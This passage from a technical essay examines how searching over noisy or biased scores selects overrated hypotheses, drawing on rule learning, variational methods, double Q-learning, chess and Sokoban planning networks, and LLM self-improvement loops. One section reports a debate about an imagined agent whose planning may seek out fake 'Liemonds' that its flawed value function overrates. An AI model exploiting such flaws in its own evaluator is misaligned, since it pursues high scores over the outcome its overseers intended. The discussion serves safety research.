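Real score errors are unlikely to be independent, but the prior still gives some protection. An error of $e_h$ nats multiplies the apparent probability of hypothesis $h$ by $e^{e_h}$. For a normal error with a mean of zero, the average of this factor is $e^{s^2/2}$. If the prior probabilities of all the false hypotheses add up to $Q$, then

$$E\Big[\sum_h P(h)\,e^{e_h}\Big] = Q\,e^{s^2/2}$$

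where the sum covers the false hypotheses. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated, so this equation holds however the errors are related.

Suppose the true hypothesis has prior probability one half, the evaluator scores it exactly, and it fits the data at least 10 nats better than any rival. A rival can win only if its $P(h)\,e^{e_h}$ exceeds $\tfrac12 e^{10}$. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds $k$ times its average with probability at most $1/k$. The chance that any rival wins is therefore at most $e^{s^2/2-10}$, or about 0.4% when $s$ is 3. Adding a billion more rivals doesn't change this bound, provided all the rivals still share the same half of the prior.

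This is an advantage over choosing from an unweighted pool, but it requires a prior that the program applies correctly and errors with a light enough tail. If the errors have an exponential tail with a scale of one nat or more, the average of $e^{e_h}$ is infinite and the limit is useless. A systematic error also removes the advantage. If the evaluator always overrates one style of false theory by 15 nats, the program in this example will pick such a theory whenever its prior is above about 0.3%.

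### The best hypothesis or the total for a family

A program that averages over hypotheses instead of picking one needs the total probability of all the hypotheses that give the same answer. This total can differ greatly from the probability of the best hypothesis.

For example, a simple theory might have a prior probability of 1/2, while a second theory comes in 64 variants, each with a prior probability of 1/128. The variants might differ only in the value of a constant that doesn't affect the prediction in question. If all 65 hypotheses fit the data equally well, their posterior probabilities equal their priors. The variants' probabilities add up to 1/2, so the two theories are equally probable. But the simple theory is 64 times as probable as any single variant, a difference of 4.2 nats in log probability.

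With exact scores, picking the highest-scoring hypothesis always selects the simple theory and so ignores half of the probability. If the scores have independent normal errors, one of the variants may score highest instead.

| Standard deviation of the errors, in nats | Average error of the luckiest variant | Chance that a variant has the top score | Average factor by which errors inflate a probability |
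| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.3 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 59% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 81% | 90 |

At a standard deviation of 2, the luckiest variant gains 4.7 nats on average, more than its penalty of 4.2. In 59% of cases, the program then reports a hypothesis with a probability below 1% as the most plausible.

Dividing the second theory more finely eventually helps. With 4,096 variants, each variant's penalty rises to 8.3 nats, while the luckiest variant gains only 7.3 nats.

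Adding up the variants' probabilities avoids choosing between individual scores, but it introduces another distortion. The program must convert the log scores to probabilities before adding them. An error of 2 nats multiplies a probability by 7.4 and an error of −2 nats multiplies it by 0.14, so the factors average 3.8 even though the errors average zero. For normal errors, the average factor is $e^{s^2/2}$, as in the last column.

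The distortion usually doesn't cancel, even though the simple theory's probability is inflated by the same factor on average. The simple theory has only one error, which is negative half the time, and then the program underrates the theory. A large family contains many errors, and a few large positive ones dominate its total, so its estimated probability is nearly always too high.

If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the estimated total for a very large family is about 7.4 times the true total. The simple theory is as probable as the family, but it looks more probable only if its own error is above 2 nats, which happens 16% of the time. With 64 variants, the family's estimated total is higher than the simple theory's estimate roughly 80% of the time.

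Subtracting $s^2/2$ from every log score wouldn't change this, because it multiplies every estimated probability by the same factor. But it helps when some hypotheses have noisier scores than others. If one family's scores have a standard deviation of 3 and another's have a standard deviation of 1, the first family has an average advantage of $e^4$, a factor of about 55. Subtracting each family's own $s^2/2$ would remove this average advantage.

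Summing still seems safer. Its average inflation depends on the size of the errors and not on how many variants the search has found, whereas the largest overestimate keeps growing as the search finds more variants. Summing also keeps the half of the probability that picking the best hypothesis discards.

If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with a scale of one nat, each hypothesis gets the top score with exactly its posterior probability, so picking the highest score is equivalent to sampling from the posterior. Programmers use this fact, called the Gumbel-max trick, to draw samples by deliberately adding noise. In the example, the simple theory would get the top score half the time, and one of the variants would get it the other half.

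With Gumbel noise of scale $b$, a hypothesis wins with probability proportional to its posterior probability raised to the power $1/b$, which is the same as sampling at temperature $b$. At a scale of 2, the simple theory has weight $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71, and the variants have a total weight of $64\times\sqrt{1/128}$, or 5.66, so a variant wins 89% of the time. The Gumbel distribution has an exponential tail, which helps explain the earlier threshold. At a scale of one nat, the search selects each length as often as the posterior does. Above that, it increasingly favours long hypotheses because there are more of them.

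### Scores that are always too low

Some plausibility scores can't overrate anything, but they can still lead a search to the wrong hypothesis. Many theories contain hidden variables, such as the true position of an object that a noisy sensor tracks. The likelihood of the data is then a sum over every possible value of those variables. To avoid computing this sum, variational methods approximate the probability distribution of the hidden variables with a simpler one, $q$, and use the score

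$$\log P(D\mid h) - G_h$$

where $G_h$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the true distribution of the hidden variables given the data. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the score is a lower bound on the log likelihood. Choosing the highest score favours theories with a high likelihood, but also theories with a small gap, which are the ones whose hidden variables happen to suit the approximation.

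Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, showed how this bias affects model fitting. A standard way to fit a model is to choose the parameters that maximize the bound, but in simple time-series models this systematically gives the wrong parameters. A simpler approximation sometimes gave less biased parameters than a more elaborate one, even though its gap was larger. This is possible because the bias comes from how the gap varies across parameters, and an error shared by all of them doesn't affect their ranking.

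A short calculation shows how large the differences can be. Suppose that, given the data, the hidden states at $T$ successive times follow a bell-curve distribution in which each state depends directly only on its neighbours. Every state has the same variance, and neighbouring states have a correlation of $\rho$. The simplest variational approximation treats all the states as independent. Its smallest possible gap is

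$$G = \frac{T-2}{2}\ln(1+\rho^2) - \frac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

For 100 time steps, the gap is 11.1 nats if the correlation is 0.5 and 29.9 nats if it is 0.9. The search would therefore rank a theory with weakly linked states above one with strongly linked states, even if the second theory's log posterior were 18 nats higher.

More data doesn't necessarily help. The difference between the two gaps grows by about 0.19 nats per time step, so extra data favours the theory with strongly linked states only if that theory fits better by an average of more than 0.19 nats per step.

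Even the winner's score is too low here, so the optimizer's curse in its original form doesn't occur. The ranking can still be badly distorted. Checking only whether the winning score is too optimistic would miss this distortion, and shrinkage designed for random errors would not correct it.

### Oversearching in rule learning

Rule learning is a much simpler setting in which researchers have tested whether a wider search finds worse hypotheses. The hypotheses are rules such as "if a patient has a fever and a rash, then the diagnosis is measles". The program usually builds them by beam search, adding one condition at a time to an empty rule, and scores every rule on training cases. The true value is the accuracy of the rules on new cases.

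*Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning* (Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, 1995) reported that searching more extensively for rules lowered accuracy on many of the real-world problems it examined. According to *GPU-Accelerated Parameter Optimization for Classification Rule Learning* (Harris, Panangadan and Prasanna, 2016), Quinlan and Cameron-Jones suspected that any training set contains "fluke theories", which fit the training cases well but predict poorly. The more rules a program tries, the more likely it is to find a fluke theory.

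They scored rules with the Laplace estimate. If a rule applies to $p$ positive cases and $n$ negative ones, its score is

$$\frac{p+1}{p+n+2}$$

A rule that applies to 80 positive cases and 10 negative ones scores 0.88, which is lower than the 0.90 for a rule that applies to only 8 cases, all positive. If half of all cases are positive, a meaningless rule that applies to 8 cases has a 1 in 256 chance of applying only to positive ones. Among 10 independent rules of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is about 4%, and among 1,000 it is 98%.

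The prior penalty discussed earlier would reject this fluke. Relative to guessing that half the cases are positive, the perfect record on 8 cases improves the fit by only 5.5 nats, while the larger rule improves it by about 31. With 50 possible conditions, there are 19,600 three-condition rules, so a uniform prior over them gives each a penalty of 9.9 nats, which is enough to reject the fluke but not the larger rule. The Laplace estimate includes no penalty for the number of rules the program could have tried.

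Quinlan and Cameron-Jones proposed limiting the search instead. Their layered search begins with a greedy search and widens it in stages. As Harris and colleagues describe it, the program stops when two widenings in a row fail to find a better rule. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones found that the resulting theories were often more accurate than those from a greedy search or a moderately wide beam search. Layered search is less likely to find a fluke because it examines fewer rules, but it still selects a fluke that it finds early.

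### The effect depends on the score

The original experiments used one scoring rule and no truly exhaustive search. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, repeated the test with nine scoring rules on 22 small and medium-sized data sets. Their searches ranged from keeping one candidate rule at each length to trying every possible rule, and they measured accuracy on cases the program hadn't used for learning.

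More search improved the results with some scores, such as precision (the share of a rule's cases that are positive), but worsened them with more complex scores. With Laplace, the score from the 1995 study, the results went up and down without a clear trend. The differences were small, with average accuracy staying between 77% and 79% for the odds ratio, which improved with more search, and between 80% and 82% for the relative cost measure, which got worse. The relative cost measure was therefore still more accurate than the odds ratio at every search width.

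Janssen and Fürnkranz also limited the program to one rule per class, plus a default answer. Exhaustive search then helped with eight of the nine scores. With precision as the score, for example, exhaustive search raised accuracy from 64.7% to 68.6%, and the rules became longer. This is evidence against a simple version of the fluke explanation, in which exhaustive search should find misleading rules just as easily when it looks for only one. The harm seen with complete rule sets may depend on how the rules interact.

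They concluded that greedy and exhaustive search need different scores. They also recommended replacing the single formula that rule learners usually use with two scores, one used during the search to measure whether a partial rule could become a good one, and another used at the end to measure how well the finished rule predicts. Fadeeva and colleagues' step scorer had a similar problem because it rated correctness instead of usefulness.

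### Adjusting the score to the search

One of the complex scores, the m-estimate, is a form of shrinkage. It adds $m$ imaginary cases to each rule, with the same share of positives as the whole data set. With a data set that is half positive and an $m$ of 22.5, a value recommended on the basis of earlier experiments, the rule with 8 positives and no negatives scores only 0.63, while the rule with 80 positives and 10 negatives scores 0.81.

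In *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It*, Možina and colleagues (2006) found that the m-estimate solves only part of the problem, although rule-learning researchers widely believed it was a full solution. Their remedy uses permutation tests, in which the program shuffles the labels of the training cases so that no rule has any real predictive power, and then searches again. The best score in the new search is due to luck alone, so it shows how much of the original best rule's score could also be luck.

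Running a network's search on shuffled data could also measure how often it finds theories that fit by chance. It wouldn't reliably detect the network's systematic errors, because shuffled data might not contain the patterns that lead the network to overrate a theory.

If the m-estimate were a posterior mean with exactly the right prior, selection would cause no disappointment. But a fixed $m$ can't be right for every data set, and a wide search may reach a population with fewer good rules. Harris and colleagues therefore argued that the program should choose $m$ and the search width together.

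They tested this on 1,000 artificial data sets, each with 50,000 to 500,000 training cases and up to 20 real rules hidden among random features. The baseline kept five rules at each length and used an $m$ of 22.5. The alternatives chose from eight values of $m$ and nine search widths between 1 and 1,000 using cross-validation, which holds back part of the training data to compare settings. The table shows how often each alternative found more precise rules than the baseline on new data.

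| Settings chosen for each data set | Better | Worse | Tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search width only | 419 | 403 | 178 |
| $m$ only | 420 | 344 | 236 |
| Both | 511 | 416 | 73 |
| Both, and a maximum rule length | 494 | 438 | 68 |

Adjusting the search width alone made no clear difference. Adjusting $m$, which controls how strongly the program shrinks the scores of rules that apply to few cases, helped. Adjusting both gave the most wins, though it still did worse than the baseline on 416 data sets. Cross-validation also selected large search widths more often when it could change $m$ as well. A wide search was therefore more useful when the program could also adjust $m$.

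These experiments are only a partial guide to a neural network that scores theories. A rule learner calculates its scores exactly, and its errors come from limited training data, so new cases can expose a fluke. The network's errors come from the calculation itself, so new data may not expose them. Testing on held-out data would show which theories predict badly, but not whether the network had misjudged their prior probability or the fit of theories that have made the same predictions so far.

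## Whether training removes the effect

Most of the searches described so far ran outside the evaluator, which had not been trained on their results. But when a network searches internally, training jointly adjusts the parts that propose candidates, score them and turn the winner into an answer. If inflated scores lead to wrong or overconfident answers, training will change the network to reduce those errors. People disagree about whether this correction still works when the network searches more than it did in training or is given different data.

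### What training corrects

Suppose a network compares some candidates, finds a winner with a score of $s$ and reports an estimate $g(s)$ of the winner's true value. Training on the squared error of the answer minimizes

$$E\big[(v_w-g(s))^2\big]$$

The best possible function is $g(s)=E[v_w\mid s]$, the average true value of winners with score $s$. This is a form of shrinkage in which the prior comes from the training examples. A network that learned this function would be right on average about its winners. Its internal scores could still be too high if later layers lowered them.

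The guarantee covers only the training problems and the amount of search done in training. It also requires accurate training targets. In the Scientist AI proposal, some targets would be estimates from the network itself, so training wouldn't penalize errors that the targets share.

In the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, two commenters argue about a similar case, an imagined agent that has learned to make diamonds. Its value function scores plans accurately in ordinary cases but would also give high scores to certain fakes, called "Liemonds". One commenter expects the agent's planning to find the fakes, because it searches for whatever scores highest. The other replies that training strengthened only the lines of thought that led to diamonds, so the agent has no reason to look for flaws in its own value function.

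If that reply is right, fewer overrated candidates will enter the comparison. But random errors are enough to cause the optimizer's curse, even without a deliberate search for flaws.

The commenter who expects trouble also argues that training repairs only the flaws it exposes. New kinds of fake may become possible later, and the agent will have no correction for them. This commenter thinks training would mostly repair the value function and leave the habit of trying odd plans in place, since the habit is rewarded each time until the value function is corrected. The other commenter expects the habit to fade, because it brings no overall benefit while useful habits keep growing stronger. Neither cites an experiment that settles the question.

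### A correction learned on ten candidates

An example shows how a learned correction can fail. On each problem, all the candidates are equally good, but their shared value varies widely between problems. The score errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With ten candidates, the highest score is 1.54 too high on average, so a network whose later layers receive only that score would learn to subtract 1.54.

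If the network later compares 1,000 candidates, the highest score is 3.24 nats too high, and 1.70 nats remain after the subtraction. If the errors were 2 nats instead of 1, 3.4 nats would remain, which would make a hypothesis look 30 times as probable as it is.

The correction can also fail to prevent a wrong choice. Suppose there is one more option, which the network scores exactly and which is better than all the others by 1. After the subtraction, one of the others still scores higher if the largest error exceeds 2.54. This happens 5% of the time with ten candidates and 99.6% of the time with 1,000.

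New data can inflate the best score as much as extra search can. If the errors on a new subject have a standard deviation of 2, the best of only ten scores is too high by 3.08 on average.

However, some learned rules work at any search width. When true values and errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, as in an earlier example, the top-scoring candidate's true value is on average half its score, whether the search compared ten candidates or 1,000. A network that learned to halve the score would therefore be right on average at both widths. One that learned to subtract 1.09, the average excess at width ten, would still be 1.20 too high on average at width 1,000. Training at width ten favours halving, because its mean squared error is 0.50, compared with 0.67 for subtraction.

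When all the candidates are equally good, the network could also average the scores instead of taking the highest, which also works at any width. The outcome therefore depends partly on which rule the network learns. Even halving fails if the errors grow relative to the differences between candidates.

### Networks given more computation than in training

Training can teach a network to cope with unreliable predictions. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes agents that learn to interpret futures simulated by a learned model. An agent with a deliberately poor model did about as well as one with a good model, apparently by ignoring the later, less reliable parts of each simulation. An ordinary search that estimated the value of each action directly from the simulations failed badly with the poor model. However, the agent had trained with the poor model,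 so the result doesn't show how it would handle a new kind of error.

Looped transformers allow a more direct test of changing the budget, because they apply the same layers repeatedly and can run for more iterations than in training. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained them on artificial questions that require chaining several facts, as in "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*". A network trained with eight iterations on chains of up to 12 facts could answer questions requiring chains of up to 19 when it ran for more iterations.

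The correct answer's lead over its strongest rival peaked and then fell as the iterations continued, which researchers call overthinking. The lead fell much more slowly in a network trained with a varying number of iterations. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), a model trained with 18 steps got 52% of its answers exactly right at about 18 steps, 66% at 36 and 64% at 63.

*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) recounts that a 2022 study prevented overthinking by feeding the problem in again at every step and training from partly finished states. Kohli and colleagues found that feeding the problem in again didn't solve overthinking for their questions.

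These results partly support both sides, since the networks kept improving well beyond their training budget before they declined. They don't show that inflated scores caused the decline. An extra iteration may not compare any more candidates, and repeated processing could instead push the network's internal state outside the range it learned to handle.

### Evidence that trained networks look ahead

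The dispute matters only if trained networks search internally, and the best evidence for this comes from games. The policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero can choose a move without outside search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained a simple probe on the network's internal activity. In positions where the network found a single best line, the probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Changing the activity on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and of several lines considered together, though this varied strongly with the position.

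Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a trained network contains a plan from which its moves can be predicted about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that such a network drops a route that turns out to be blocked, and that changing its internal plan changes its behavior.

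*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other.

This last step resembles picking the highest score, but the strength of a path may not be an estimate of its value. The findings also do not show whether the winning path is overrated. They are even weaker evidence about ranking hypotheses, which is a different task from looking ahead in a game with fixed rules and a clear result. A network that predicts data could combine many explanations without ever picking one.

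The Sokoban work offers a hint about budgets, since the network solves 4.7% more levels when given extra thinking time at the start. But it trained on 10 by 10 boards, and the researchers got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend its paths by 1.4.

A chess study gives clearer evidence that learned preferences can fit the training data and fail elsewhere. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move would rank first at each layer of Leela's policy network. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in the middle layers, but the final layers replaced it, usually with a quieter move. In 97% of these cases, the network's own value estimate was higher after the right move than after its replacement.

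The researchers then weakened the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of a separate set of 8,648 such puzzles that it had previously failed, and the share it solved in a general set rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers also calculated the target that Leela's usual training would have used for the puzzles it had got wrong this way. On average, that target gave the right move 93.1% of the weight.

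Training would therefore have corrected these mistakes if the positions had come up often enough. The preference for safe play presumably helps in ordinary games, where most sacrifices fail. It may have developed partly to correct for sacrifices that look better than they are, but the study doesn't establish this.

### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

There are ways to reduce the overrating that don't depend on the network finding the right discount. The double estimator separates choosing from scoring:

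1. Train two evaluators, A and B, on separate data, so that their errors are independent.
2. Score every candidate with A and choose the highest.
3. Score the chosen candidate with B and report B's score.

If B is unbiased, its score for the winner is right on average, as with the split samples earlier. This is true for ten candidates or 1,000, whereas a learned subtraction of 1.54 works only for ten. B has to score only the winner, so it adds little computation.

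B's score can still underestimate the best value available. In the earlier bell-curve example with ten options, A picks an option worth 1.09 on average and B's score also averages 1.09, but the best of the ten averages 1.54.

Training does not always remove inflated scores. Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action, trains each estimate toward the immediate reward plus the highest estimate among the next actions. The network therefore learns from its own inflated maximum, and the errors can build up. In 2010 Hado van Hasselt applied the double estimator to Q-learning. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) traces that estimator to work by Stone in 1974.

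Van Hasselt's version keeps two sets of estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and updates one of them at random at each step. If it updates $Q_1$, the rule, as *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (2023) sets it out, is essentially

$$Q_1(x,a)\leftarrow Q_1(x,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\,Q_2\big(x',\arg\max_{a'}Q_1(x',a')\big)-Q_1(x,a)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the current situation, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward, $x'$ the next situation, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. The program uses $Q_1$ to choose the next action and $Q_2$ to estimate its value. When it updates $Q_2$, it swaps their roles.

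Independent estimators are harder to get with neural networks. Double DQN, the best-known neural version, uses an older copy of the same network as the second estimator, so the two share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that Double DQN only partly fixes the overestimation. The paper proposes learning two separate functions that train each other.

If the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.5, half of the overrating remains. For equally good options, the remaining overrating is 0.77 with ten candidates and 1.62 with 1,000. The double estimator also leaves A's choice unchanged, so it corrects the reported value without preventing a bad choice.

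### Training on what the search selects

Another approach is to train the evaluator on the candidates that the search picks. For hypotheses, this could work as follows:

1. Run the search with the current evaluator and save the winners.
2. Find the true value of each winner with a more exact method.
3. Train the evaluator on these values, along with a random sample of other candidates.
4. Repeat the search with the improved evaluator.

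Sandmann and colleagues describe a similar process in Leela's training. The program plays against itself, choosing its moves by tree search, and the network learns to predict the result from the positions that arise. If the network overrates a type of position, the search will steer games towards it, and the network will learn from the losses to lower its estimate. The random sample in step 3 guards against the opposite problem, seen in the Atari agents, of an evaluator that has learned little about options it rarely picks. Atari agents trained with search from the start did generally benefit from deeper search.

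A simple calculation suggests that this method can work well when conditions stay the same. Suppose a certain flaw puts a bad candidate at the top of the ranking, affects a share $f$ of all candidates, and disappears after training has met it once. Training on $N$ candidates misses the flaw with probability of about $e^{-fN}$. A later search over $n$ candidates meets it with probability of at most $fn$. The chance that both happen is therefore at most

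$$fn\,e^{-fN}\;\le\;\frac{n}{eN}$$

With a million training problems of ten candidates each, $N$ is 10 million. This flaw would affect a later search over 1,000 candidates at most 0.004% of the time. Searching 100 times as many candidates as each training problem contained does little harm here, because training covered far more candidates in total than any one search.

The calculation assumes that later candidates come from the same population as those in training. A flaw that affects one candidate in a billion during training might affect one in a hundred on a new subject, and then the limit no longer applies. The calculation also covers only one flaw at a time, and a network could have thousands.

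### Selection in self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly revise their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions of its current instruction. The program scores them on a small set of test questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The experiment shows how selection errors behave when a system keeps choosing by the same imperfect measure. It doesn't test whether training removes the effect, because the loop never retrains the model.

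For the best of $K$ candidates, before the program decides whether to accept it, the measured gain exceeds the true gain by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K + E[c] \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sigma^2=\tau^2+\epsilon^2,\quad h^2=\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the spread of the candidates' true effects, $\epsilon$ is the noise specific to each candidate, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four candidates. All the candidates share the error $c$ because each is compared with the same current instruction on the same questions. With fresh questions, $c$ averages zero and the formula becomes the earlier one for raw scores.

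Suppose true effects have a spread of 3 percentage points, and the noise is 5.6 points with 16 questions and 1.4 points with 256. The formula gives an overstatement of about 5.1 points with 16 questions and 0.6 with 256. When most changes are harmful, keeping only apparent improvements increases the overstatement. If a single candidate's true effect is $-\epsilon$, its measured gain is correct on average, but too high by about $1.53\epsilon$ on average when the program accepts the candidate.

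Reusing the questions adds an effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose the current instruction is right 70% of the time but got a lucky 80% on the test questions. A new version that is right 75% of the time and scores 75% on the same questions will be rejected. The lucky score can block harmful changes as well as real improvements. Scores overstated the gains from later accepted changes by less than the formula for fresh questions predicted. Hu and Tang consider this consistent with lock-in but don't claim to have isolated the cause.

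The pre-registered study tested four combinations of a model and a task, with eight runs of each version. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). When the loop reused 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 reused questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also increased real improvement on TREC, from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model, but not on GSM8K.

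They compared four rules for accepting a change:

- Greedy acceptance keeps the best version if it scores higher than the current one.
- The significance rule also requires the gain to pass a statistical test at the 5% level.
- The Bayes rule shrinks the gains, using a prior from earlier pilot runs, and requires both the measured gain and its posterior mean to be positive.
- Select-then-confirm picks a version on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.

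The table shows how much more or less real improvement two of the rules achieved than greedy acceptance, in percentage points, with 16 questions.

| Model and task | Bayes rule | Select-then-confirm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model, TREC | −1.3 | +2.1 |
| Small model, Banking77 | +1.1 | −1.7 |
| Larger model, TREC | −2.5 | −6.4 |
| Small model, GSM8K | −5.7 | −0.4 |
| All runs | −2.1 | −1.6 |

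Neither overall difference was statistically significant. The significance rule did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points with the small model and 12.3 with the larger one. Stricter rules avoid some bad changes but also reject good ones, and on TREC most of the first rewrites were improvements. Select-then-confirm is a kind of double estimator, but each half had only eight questions. The loop also kept reusing both halves, so the second half stopped being an independent check.

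Hu and Tang measured the gain more accurately with a separate check at the end. They scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, with a tenth as much evaluation as the loop required.

### Measurements that would decide it

Researchers could train a network to rank hypotheses using one search budget, then plot its accuracy and confidence at many others. If the network has learned a general correction, its confidence should match its accuracy well beyond the training budget. If the correction fits only that budget, the network should become overconfident as the search grows, and its accuracy may fall. Training a second network with varying budgets would show whether this failure is easy to prevent.

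The plot should use problems harder than those in training, because easy ones leave little room for extra search to help. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) applies this test to looped networks and also requires that further iterations leave the final answer unchanged. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* distinguishes when an answer first becomes correct from when it becomes correct and stays so. A long gap would mean the network often reaches the right answer and then moves away from it.

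A drop in accuracy could have other causes, so researchers would also have to measure the scores. With a few thousand possible hypotheses and a simple likelihood, a computer can calculate every posterior probability exactly, and researchers could compare the network's score for each selected hypothesis with the exact value. If training only subtracts a fixed amount from the scores, the average excess over the exact values would grow with search width, but there would be no average excess if training produces a correction that works at any width.

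The same comparison on randomly chosen hypotheses would separate selection from a general tendency to score too high:

| Error on random hypotheses | Error on selected hypotheses | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About zero | About zero | The correction works at this budget |
| About zero | Clearly positive | The search favours overrated hypotheses |
| Clearly positive | About the same | The network overrates hypotheses in general |

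This wouldn't take much data. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 nats, 400 independent problems would be enough to estimate the average error to within about 0.1 nats.

If the search happens inside the network, researchers would first need to locate its internal scores, perhaps with probes like those used on the chess and Sokoban networks. They could then compare how much the internal scores and the final answer each overestimate the true value. An inflated internal score with an accurate answer would be direct evidence of a learned discount. Repeating the measurement with a larger search budget would show whether the discount grows as much as the inflation.
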